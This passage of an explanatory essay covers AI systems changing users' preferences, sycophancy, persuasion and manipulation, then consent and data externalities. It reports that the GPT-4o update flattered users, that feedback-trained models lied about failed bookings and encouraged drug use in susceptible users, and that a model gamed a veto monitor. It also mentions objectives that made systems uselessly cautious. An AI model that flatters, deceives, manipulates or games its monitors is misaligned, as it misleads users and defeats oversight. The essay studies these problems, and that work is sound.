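Each of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared either encouraged bad influence or made the system too cautious to be much use. It helps to look at how a preference changed as well as whose it is. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines how people's moral judgements shift over time. It distinguishes legitimate changes, such as when people learn what they think by working through the decisions, from changes that an AI system should ignore. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*,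 argue that people build their preferences through interaction, so a system can't simply discover those preferences and serve them. They would judge the whole course of a person's changes by whether it is coherent, grounded in fact, endorsed on reflection and protected from manipulation.

If Maya starts watching the quarrel shows because her sister recommends them, the robot should play them. But if the robot changed her tastes against her wishes, it has wronged her, and her later approval can amount to forgiveness but not consent. She still decides what to watch tonight, but the robot should tell her what it did and offer to help her reverse the change.

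### What users' approval rewards

Something similar happened in a mass-market product on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

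The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that its changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT's memory feature strengthened the effect. Some expert testers had raised concerns about the model's style, but OpenAI had no specific test for excessive agreeableness and relied on positive results from other tests, including small trials with users. Those trials were a poor safeguard because a model that has learned to please people will do well in them. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the ratings may not fully explain the flattery.

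*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows why users' approval rewards flattery. The researchers tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not in the wrong in 51% of these cases. In a separate experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with either a flattering model or a franker one. Those who got the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The other person in the conflict had no say in this and may never get an apology.

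In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, the models learned to tell users that the booking had gone through. In therapy-like conversations, they learned to encourage violence or drug use in users who wanted encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible in this way, the models learned to recognise them from hints about their character and behaved properly with everyone else.

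A model that cannot recognise users who want validation flatters everyone a little more. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a model in conversation with simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of these users from 0% to 50%, then tested the model on 1,000 posts from the same kind of forum. Before training, the model cleared 34% of the writers who were at fault. That figure rose by three to four percentage points for every ten-point increase in the share of validation-seekers. The model still distinguished writers who were at fault from those who were not as well as before, but it cleared both more often.

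Some of the writers asked the model to tell them directly if they were in the wrong, but this did not measurably protect them. The rate at which the model cleared them rose by 11 points, compared with 13 for writers who made no request. One group's wish for comfort had therefore changed what the model told other people, including those who had asked it to be direct. The experiment used small models and artificial users, but Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in five of the six usable models that other developers had trained for empathy and released. Standard tests for flattery did not detect the change, as was often the case in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

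### How far AI systems can move people

Models trained on approval influence people as a by-product, but other researchers have measured the effect of instructing models to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI systems shifted people's agreement with political statements by 5.9 percentage points more than professional canvassers did, and by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the topics. They increased the average amount people donated to a charity from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizable effects on political behaviour.

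The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. People were bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that their partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

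These effects fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier British study, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. In follow-up surveys five to ten months after the newer experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about a single conversation but less so about a household robot, which talks to the same people every day.

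People's preferences can also shift when nobody has told the model to change them. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The shift also appeared among people who had asked for a human, although they mostly rated talking to the AI no better than others rated talking to a stranger.

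Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. The share who said they would turn to an AI about personal matters rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who said they would turn to a person fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Preferences hardly changed in the group that discussed impersonal topics, so the personal conversations are the likely cause. The researchers did not track whom people actually turned to. Everyone had consented to take part in the studies, but it is much less clear that they had consented to wanting less human company, and those who now want less may see no reason to complain.

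### Help, persuasion and manipulation

One could object that every teacher, nurse and friend changes what people want, so objecting to influence means objecting to help as well. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) defines a robot's behaviour as influential if it improves the robot's score and makes the human act differently. In its example, a self-driving car tries to get a speeding driver to keep to a safe speed. This counts as influence under the definition, but few people would object to it. Kanwal and Tran add that schools deliberately cultivate tolerance and self-control, and that health campaigns try to change smokers' desires.

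Designers only need to rule out certain kinds of influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of persuasion. Rational persuasion has transparent goals and offers facts and reasons that people can weigh. Manipulation deliberately bypasses people's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

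A team at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro in conversations with people in Britain, the United States and India, and looked for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. In conversations about public policy, the model used at least one cue in 30.3% of its replies when the researchers told it to use them. It still did so in 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone. How often the model used the cues did not consistently predict how often it changed people's minds. Counting cues can show whether a system uses disrespectful methods, but not how much influence it has over its users.

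A useful test for doubtful cases is whether the influence would still work if the system explained it. Music would still get Maya's father out of bed if the robot told him that was why it played it, but "two seats left" would stop working on Maya if a booking agent told her that it always says this to make people buy. The test fails for a persuader that relies on volume, because it could announce that it is about to make 37 claims in a quarter of an hour and people would still be unable to check them. A limit on speed and length would help more there than a ban on tricks, since it removed the AI's advantage over the coached debaters.

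### Safeguards

The most direct safeguard is to train a system so that it gets no reward for changing people. If the robot were trained only on each evening's mark, it would never make the switch, because the switch starts with ten bad evenings. But some influence brings an immediate reward. Clickbait gets a click today and reduces trust later, so a system trained only on immediate results would still use it. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one reason YouTube explored training its recommender over longer periods. They also tried forbidding a system to cause any departure from how a person would have developed without it. In most of their examples, this left the system with nothing it was allowed to do.

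A milder approach subtracts a penalty for each predicted change. The switch gains the robot 3 points an evening, so the designers could remove the gain by subtracting 3 points for every evening on which Maya's tastes differ from what they would otherwise have been. But they would have to predict those other tastes, and nobody can observe what Maya would like if she had never owned a robot. The penalty would also discourage the robot from helping her father to enjoy his walks again. If the designers limited only the speed of change, a shift of half a point a month would pass every check and add up to six points in a year, so they would have to limit the total change as well.

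People can also authorise some kinds of influence in advance. Maya might let the robot nag her about her tax return but forbid it to make her fonder of its maker's products. This leaves the decision to her earlier self and still allows influence she welcomes. Advance authorisation also helps people like the user who banned sweets and then asked for a lava cake. If that user had added that they could cancel the ban by asking again the next day, they could have changed their mind, but not because of a passing craving.

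Because of Kumar's problem, the robot must not choose when or how to ask for such permission. The part of the software that asks should have no access to Maya's moods and habits, and the maker should set the same wording and date for all its customers. If a plain form appears on the first of the month, the robot can't time the request for a Friday when Maya is in a good mood. Her choices must also affect how the maker trains the model, since the writers who asked Zhang and colleagues' model for honesty did so too late to change what it had learned. When the researchers included each user's goal in the model's training, it mostly reserved its flattery for those who wanted it.

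An outside adviser, such as Maya's brother, can help if he gets his information separately and gains nothing from her answer. Shi and colleagues suggest that AI systems could encourage people in emotional conversations to contact others too. Using a second AI system as the adviser is cheaper but less reliable. Williams and colleagues used another model to veto harmful conversations before they could affect training. The booking model stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. If developers train a system against a monitor, the system learns to get the monitor's approval as well as the user's.

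The law can set a minimum. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative uses of AI, including subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. But as Akbulut and colleagues point out, the ban applies only where the practice causes significant harm or is likely to. That threshold keeps courts from judging every pushy advertisement, but it also means the ban would not cover Maya's evenings, and probably not a chatbot that made millions of people slightly less willing to apologise. Enforcement is difficult too, because people whom a system has steered into approving see no reason to complain. Regulators would have to test systems themselves, for instance by comparing what users want before and after several months of use.

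### When the system can forecast the answer

A prediction of what a person will say is not permission, however accurate it is. The case for relying on a prediction is strongest when a patient is unconscious and a language model has been tuned on the patient's own data, because the alternatives are a relative's guess or a standard treatment. Even then, doctors should, where medically possible, prefer a treatment that the patient can reverse on waking.

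Maya's father is a harder case because he is awake. A model trained on his old letters might predict that, when he wrote them, he would have agreed to let the robot lift him. If he pushes the robot away today, it should stop unless he is in danger, because if it continued, it would be using force on a man who is refusing now.

When people can answer for themselves, predictions of their consent can be accurate overall yet wrong about everyone who would refuse. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 guests don't mind being photographed. Software that predicts a yes for everyone is 99% accurate, but it is wrong about all ten who mind, and asking would identify them.

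Maya may also have no settled answer for the system to forecast. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often form a preference while someone is asking about it. In a well-known experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people favoured a medical treatment when they heard its survival rate rather than its death rate, although the odds were the same. Whether Maya "would agree if asked" can therefore depend on the wording. A system that only imagines asking her may find a wording that gets a yes, as the babysitter did with the child. If its training rewards accurate forecasts, it will also score better as Maya becomes more predictable, which gives it another incentive to influence her.

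Asking Maya does more than even a perfect forecast of her answer could. When the maker asks to keep the kitchen recordings, she learns that somebody wants them. She can bargain, set conditions or refuse out of annoyance, and she keeps her right over them until she answers. This matters little for trivial choices. The robot need not ask about the cream in her coffee, because she can see what it is doing and stop it at once, but she can't see what the maker does with the recordings.

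A very capable system could go further and negotiate with a detailed model of Maya, giving the model as much time and intelligence as the system itself had. The result might be fairer than any bargain the real Maya could strike. She would still have to hear the terms and be free to reject them, because otherwise the system would have reached an agreement only with its own software.

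## Consent when one person's data reveals others

Maya's supermarket gives discounts to loyalty programme members, who answer questions about their households and let the shop analyse what they buy. Maya declines to join because she doesn't want the shop to know that she cares for a man with dementia. The shop asked her honestly and respects her answer, but it can still use what members disclosed to work out most of what she withheld.

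### What the volunteers give away

Suppose 5% of the shop's 100,000 customers care for a relative with dementia, and 10,000 customers join. If members resemble other customers, 500 members are carers. The shop finds that 300 of these carers regularly buy a mix of products such as thickened drinks, continence pads and door alarms, as do 190 of the other 9,500 members. Of the 490 members who buy the mix, 61% are carers. Maya buys it too and always pays with the same bank card, so the shop can raise its estimate that she is a carer from 5% to 61%.

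If she had joined, the shop would have found 301 carers among 491 buyers, which is still 61%. Her refusal keeps one confirmed fact out of the database but hardly changes the rule that the shop applies to her. Mass refusal would also change the rule little. If only 1,000 customers joined, the shop would expect 30 carers among 49 buyers, which is again 61%, but the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points instead of 4. The shop would struggle to make a useful estimate only if about 100 customers joined, because just five or so would buy the mix.

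*Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (Barocas and Nissenbaum, 2014) uses the term "tyranny of the minority" for cases where information that a few people disclose makes it possible to infer the same information about people who did not disclose it. To predict which customers were pregnant, the retailer Target learned which purchases go with pregnancy from the few customers who had signed up to its baby shower registry, then looked for the same purchases in everyone else's records.

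Any useful model can be used to infer things about people whose data it was not trained on. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) points out that a model generalises because the correlations it has learned hold for the whole population, whichever sample it was trained on. Even perfect unlearning would not help Maya, because those correlations never depended on her data.

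A customer's refusal to answer a shop's questions would protect her better if it also covered her purchases. If she paid cash, the shop would have no record of her purchases to which it could apply the rule it learned from other customers. But other people can often reveal the information she withholds.

### Friends, relatives and the meaning of a refusal

*Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (2017) estimates the best accuracy any method could reach in predicting a person's online activity. Data from the person's social contacts alone gave 95% of that accuracy, and eight or nine contacts were enough to match the person's own data. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) puts the limit at 60.8% using contacts alone and 64.0% overall, though working systems may fall well short of both. *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)* (Horvát,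 Hanselmann and colleagues, 2012) used members' email contacts to infer a substantial share of the relationships between people who had never joined the network.

A person's genetic data also reveals information about their relatives. *Assessing Privacy Vulnerabilities in Genetic Data Sets* cites an estimate that a database covering 2% of a population would contain a third cousin of nearly everyone in that population. In *My sister's keeper?*, Cassa, Schmidt and colleagues (2008) inferred one sibling's genetic variants from another's with 91.9% accuracy at positions where the less common variant is fairly rare. At those positions, a guess would often be right even without the sibling's data.

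Predictions of personality are weaker. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* reports correlations of 0.29 to 0.40 between people's traces on social media and their personality traits, and even the highest accounts for only 16% of the variation between people. Weak predictions can still do harm if a company acts on them. In the supermarket example, 4,900 of the 100,000 customers buy the mix, and the shop would mistake 1,900 of them for carers.

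Refusing to share data can reveal something about a person. Suppose 30% of a car insurer's customers drive carelessly, and the insurer offers to track how people drive. If 80% of the careful drivers accept but only 30% of the careless ones do, then 60% of those who refuse are careless. An insurer that charged refusers more would be right on average, but it would also penalise careful drivers who value their privacy. *I Prefer not to Say* (2022) proposes a formal rule against this. The software must score refusers using only the data that everyone supplies, and its formula may not be adjusted to fit refusers as a group. The rule would protect drivers who decline the tracker, but a supermarket could still draw conclusions from a customer's purchases.

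### Whether a prediction wrongs anyone

Some privacy researchers deny that such predictions violate privacy. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021), ten experts defend the US Census Bureau's use of differential privacy with the example of a smoker, Mr S. Scientists had learned before he was born that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who knows that he smokes can infer that his risk is higher. To object to that inference, they write, is "to define science to be a privacy attack". The prediction also changes if he stops smoking, so in their view it is about smokers in general.

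Mühlhoff (2023) argues in *Predictive Privacy* that a company violates a person's predictive privacy when it uses many other people's data to predict personal information about that person, without their knowledge or against their will.

The disagreement shrinks if one separates learning a pattern from applying it to a particular person. Nobody wrongs Mr S. by discovering what smoking does. His doctor may use the pattern to offer him a scan, but he would have good reason to object if an employer used it to reject his job application. The volunteers' consent covers only the learning, but the supermarket knows who Maya is and can ask for her consent before applying its rule to her.

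*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that any remedy must act on the inference, and suggests purpose limits, collecting less data and differential privacy. The census experts favour differential privacy because it leaves the patterns in the data intact, but for the same reason it would do little for Maya.

### Why people sell their data too cheaply

Economists call the effect of one person's disclosure on others a data externality. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2021), in *Too Much Data*, give the example of Cambridge Analytica, which used an app that 270,000 Facebook users had downloaded to learn about some 50 million others. They define the leaked information about person i as

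Iᵢ = σᵢ² − min E[(Xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²]

where Xᵢ is the fact that a platform wants to know about that person, σᵢ² is its variance before the platform sees any data, and x̂ᵢ is the platform's guess from the data it has. The formula measures how much the data improve the guess. Iᵢ grows as other people share more, while the person's own data add less and less.

Suppose Maya's and Leila's traits have a correlation of 0.9, and a platform can buy a noisy record from each of them. Leakage is measured from 0 (nothing revealed) to 1 (everything revealed). Knowing everything about either woman would be worth €100 to the platform, but each would need €150 in compensation, so the platform should not buy their data. If Leila alone sells, her record leaks 0.5 about her and 0.405 about Maya. Selling Maya's record too would raise the leakage about Maya by only 0.222, to 0.627, so she would accept €33 for it. The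 same reasoning applies to Leila if Maya sells, so the platform offers each of them €33.

| At a price of €33 | Leaked about Maya | Maya's payment | Maya's loss of privacy | Maya's overall result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sells | 0 | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Only Maya sells | 0.5 | €33 | €75 | −€42 |
| Only Leila sells | 0.405 | €0 | €61 | −€61 |
| Both sell | 0.627 | €33 | €94 | −€61 |

Once Leila has sold, Maya loses €61 whether she refuses or sells, so one more euro would persuade her to sell. If both sell, the platform pays €67 for the two records, although Leila's alone would have cost it €75 if Maya had been certain to refuse. The platform gains €59 and each woman loses €61. An observer who saw only the price would conclude that Maya cares little about her privacy.

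Competition between platforms does not reliably solve the problem, according to Acemoglu and colleagues. They suggest that a mediator transform the records so that Leila's reveals nothing about Maya unless Maya shares hers too. The transformation needs everyone's data, though, so Maya would have to trust the mediator with her record to keep it from the platform.

Sun (2026), in *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, applies consent at the point of use instead. An insurer can charge 1 or 3 for a policy that some customers value at 1 and others at 3. It earns more by charging a customer 3 if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that she values the policy at 3. If other people's records raise its estimate of that chance for Maya from 30% to 40%, her price rises from 1 to 3. A customer whose estimate falls from 40% to 30% pays 1 instead of 3. Sun proves that, in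 this model, letting each customer veto the use of other people's records in setting her price is better than banning the disclosure or leaving it unregulated, because customers who would gain can allow it. In practice, customers would have to know how the records affected their price, and the insurer must not treat a veto as a sign that a customer would pay more.

### Viljoen's relational account

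The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen doubts that individual rights can govern data well, even when the terms are good. In *Data Governance for a Society of Equals*, Viljoen distinguishes the "vertical" relation between a person and the company that collects their data from the "horizontal" relations between that person and everyone who shares some feature with them. Privacy law and contracts deal with the vertical relation. Someone who sends their DNA to a testing company also exposes their biological family, and Viljoen objects that "I cannot consent on behalf of another".

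Privacy law usually focuses on whether a company collected data against someone's will or without paying them. Viljoen would ask whether the use of the data creates or deepens unequal relations, such as exploitation and domination. A company that sells face recognition to the police might fail that test even if everyone in its database had agreed. Other uses might pass without anyone's agreement, and Viljoen thinks some data collection could even be compulsory if it made people more equal.

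Viljoen's test explains what is wrong with the supermarket's rule better than a theory of individual consent does, but it leaves out wrongs such as secretly reading someone's diary, which need not make anybody less equal. It therefore works best as an addition to consent. Because the interests at stake belong to whole populations, Viljoen wants democratic institutions to protect them.

### Consent assemblies

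Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, propose one such institution. It follows the model of citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people study a question and make recommendations:

1. A regulator or company submits a written request that explains the proposed use of data, the reasons for it and its likely effects.
2. The organisers invite people at random and draw a panel from those who accept, balancing demographic groups and attitudes to privacy. Citizens' assemblies typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 people and seat 30 to 200.
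3. The members question companies, independent lawyers and technical experts.
4. They accept the request, accept it with conditions or reject it. Only recommendations with at least 75% support go forward.
5. A new panel reconsiders the decision when technology or the law changes.

In one example, a start-up offers to pay several platforms for images that users uploaded years earlier, to train a generative model. The users had agreed to "sharing data with third parties" before such models existed, and many photos show people who never joined the platforms. The data protection authority selects an assembly of uploaders and people who never uploaded anything, and holds a separate assembly of women and racialised people. The assembly refuses because the old agreement could not cover a technology that the users had never heard of.

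Kyi and colleagues invented this outcome to illustrate the procedure, so it is not evidence of how a real assembly would vote. Real citizens' assemblies tend to agree, however. In one study Kyi and colleagues cite, three-quarters of the proposed policies had more than 90% support.

### Who belongs, who speaks and who may dissent

The supermarket's customers show how hard it is to define the group. Its rule most affects people who buy thickened drinks and door alarms, but nobody knew they had anything in common until the shop found the pattern. An assembly could decide whether to allow a purpose, such as inferring illness from purchases, before anyone knows whom it will affect. But it would then have to represent all customers, and carers would be a small minority.

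A representative panel of 100 would include about five carers, so the shop's plan could pass with 95% of the vote even if every carer voted against it. Kyi and colleagues would hold separate assemblies for groups with special concerns and apply each group's decision to its own members. That is difficult when a photograph shows people from two groups that decided differently, so in that case the stricter decision should apply.

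A randomly selected panel resembles the public, but the public cannot vote its members out, as workers can with union officials. The members can consent for themselves, but when the panel decides on behalf of everyone else, its decision is not those people's own consent, just as the consent of the governed is not.

Kyi and colleagues admit that their scheme reduces individual autonomy, and they would let people opt out. If an assembly consents, opting out helps someone who disagrees, but it protects only her own record. If the assembly refuses, exempting people who disagree could undo the decision. Suppose Maya and Leila both promised to refuse. Neither would want to break the promise for €33, but the platform could pay Leila just over €75, then buy Maya's record for €33, and still make about €17. A collective refusal therefore has to bind people who want to sell.

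Limiting people's right to sell their own data is a use of power over them, and the justification is that the sale exposes other people. Restricting the buyer would be less intrusive. Leila could still tell anyone whatever she liked about herself, but no company could buy her record to make predictions about others.

The GDPR also requires specific consent from the individual, and Kyi and colleagues concede that an assembly may not satisfy this requirement. They suggest that assemblies could recommend defaults that individuals accept or change. Most people would probably keep the default, as most Shoptet shop owners do, but at least a public body would have set it after hearing both sides.

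### Indigenous data sovereignty

Some Indigenous peoples already govern data as groups. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance adopted the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), according to *IKTRACE* (2026). In Canada, First Nations use the principles of ownership, control, access and possession. Open Canada's *Canada Wants Sovereign AI. But Sovereign for Whom?* stresses that each nation applies them under its own protocols, and that permission to record an oral history is not permission to train an AI system on it.

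Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio and technology organisation in New Zealand, offers a working example. It belongs collectively to five iwi (tribes) of the Far North, according to RNZ, the country's public broadcaster. Te Hiku needed recordings to build speech recognition for te reo Māori, the Māori language. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that in ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000 phrases, which gave the developers more than 300 hours of labelled speech. The Kaitiakitanga licence, under which people contributed, lets Te Hiku use the recordings only for the benefit of Māori. Te Hiku refused companies that offered to buy the recordings. The licence also covers its partnerships with outside organisations, according to the UN telecommunications agency ITU.

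Each speaker agreed individually, and an organisation that predated the recordings then decided who else could use them. A speaker who disliked a later decision could still sell a new recording of their own voice. The licence binds only those who accept it, so it would not stop a developer from scraping Māori broadcasts elsewhere on the web.

It isn't always clear which group should decide. Jeff Ward, who runs the Indigenous technology firm Animikii, asks in BetaKit's *Q&A* whether the design of moccasins that he beads belongs to him or to a wider culture. Te Ao Māori News' *New Māori data sovereignty framework aims to protect data in AI systems* (2026) describes a detailed attempt to settle such questions, a framework that Karaitiana Taiuru presented in late November 2026. It gives developers 80 mandatory requirements and sorts Māori data into three classes. Developers may use "noa" data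 in AI systems, must consult the guardians of "tapu" data, and must keep "rāhui" data offline, where the relevant Māori authority manages it. The framework recognises tribes, subtribes, meeting grounds and schools as distinct parts of Māori society. It is at an early stage and applies only to companies that commit to it. Taiuru says many organisations deny holding any Māori data because they have never labelled it.

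### Data trusts and unions

In a data trust, trustees manage people's data under a legal duty to serve them. A data union bargains for its members. A union could help Maya and Leila because together they would demand at least €188 for records worth €125 to the platform, so there would be no sale. But the union would have to keep its members from selling separately. People can also put pressure on companies by withdrawing their data together, and Kyi and colleagues cite research showing that data strikes and deliberately corrupted data can damage computing systems.

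This bargaining power depends on scarcity. Te Hiku could set terms because few others had hundreds of hours of labelled Māori speech. A union of supermarket customers would have far less power, since the shop's estimate stays at about 61% even if 99% of customers refuse. Data commons run by Indigenous communities are more promising, and UNESCO's *Call for applications* invites teams to an incubator for them. The incubator offers mentoring and technical guidance and has no results yet.

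### Public regulation instead of consent

Barocas and Nissenbaum compare the use of personal data with medical research, where a review board must approve a study before patients are asked to join, so consent is not the only protection. With data, almost any practice becomes permissible once somebody clicks "agree". They want society to decide which uses of data to rule out before asking anyone to consent.

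Mühlhoff tells heise online's *AI models* that consent and objection are the wrong tools for dealing with collective effects. Anonymising the data doesn't solve the problem either, because a developer can train a model on anonymous records and use it to make predictions about people who were never in them. A law could instead forbid insurers from inferring illness in a customer's family, regardless of what data they use or who consented. This would make Maya safer without requiring her to pay cash, read any terms or persuade thousands of strangers to refuse.

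But she could not waive the rule in return for a discount, as she could with Sun's consent right. Legislatures also decide by majority, so carers might do no better there than in an assembly, though they could campaign, go to court and vote. A badly drafted ban could stop harmless learning. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) gives the example of Google using people's searches to estimate the spread of flu, which can help people who never searched for anything.

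Lawmakers could therefore let companies learn patterns, ban the most harmful uses outright, and require companies to get a person's agreement before using a sensitive prediction about them. The supermarket could still find out which products carers buy and stock more of them. It could put leaflets about respite care by the till, but it could not post one to Maya unless she had asked for it.
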